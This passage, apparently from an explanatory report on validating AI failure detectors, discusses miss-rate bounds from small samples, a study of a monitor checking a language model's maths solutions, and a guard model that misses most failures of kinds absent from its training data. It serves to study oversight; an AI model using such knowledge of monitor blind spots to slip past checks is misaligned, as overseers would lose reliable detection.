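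| 3,000 | 0.03% | 0.10% |

A developer with ten failures could train on five and test on the other five. Even if the detector caught all five, its miss rate could be as high as 45%. Training on all ten should give a better detector but leaves none for a separate test. The figures also assume the failures are independent, and thirty records of the same incident may provide little more information than one.

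Schirmer and colleagues tested their method on a monitor that looks for errors in a language model's solutions to maths problems. The miss rate stayed at or below the target, but the monitor raised many false alarms when the target was low.

Their guarantee also requires future failures to come from the same source as the known ones. Feng and colleagues had 784 familiar failures in their test set, enough to measure the guard model's recall of 90.8% to within about two percentage points. The model missed about one in eleven of these failures, but more than two in three failures of the kinds that Feng and colleagues had left out of its training data. A developer who saw only the first result would expect the lower miss rate for future failures too.
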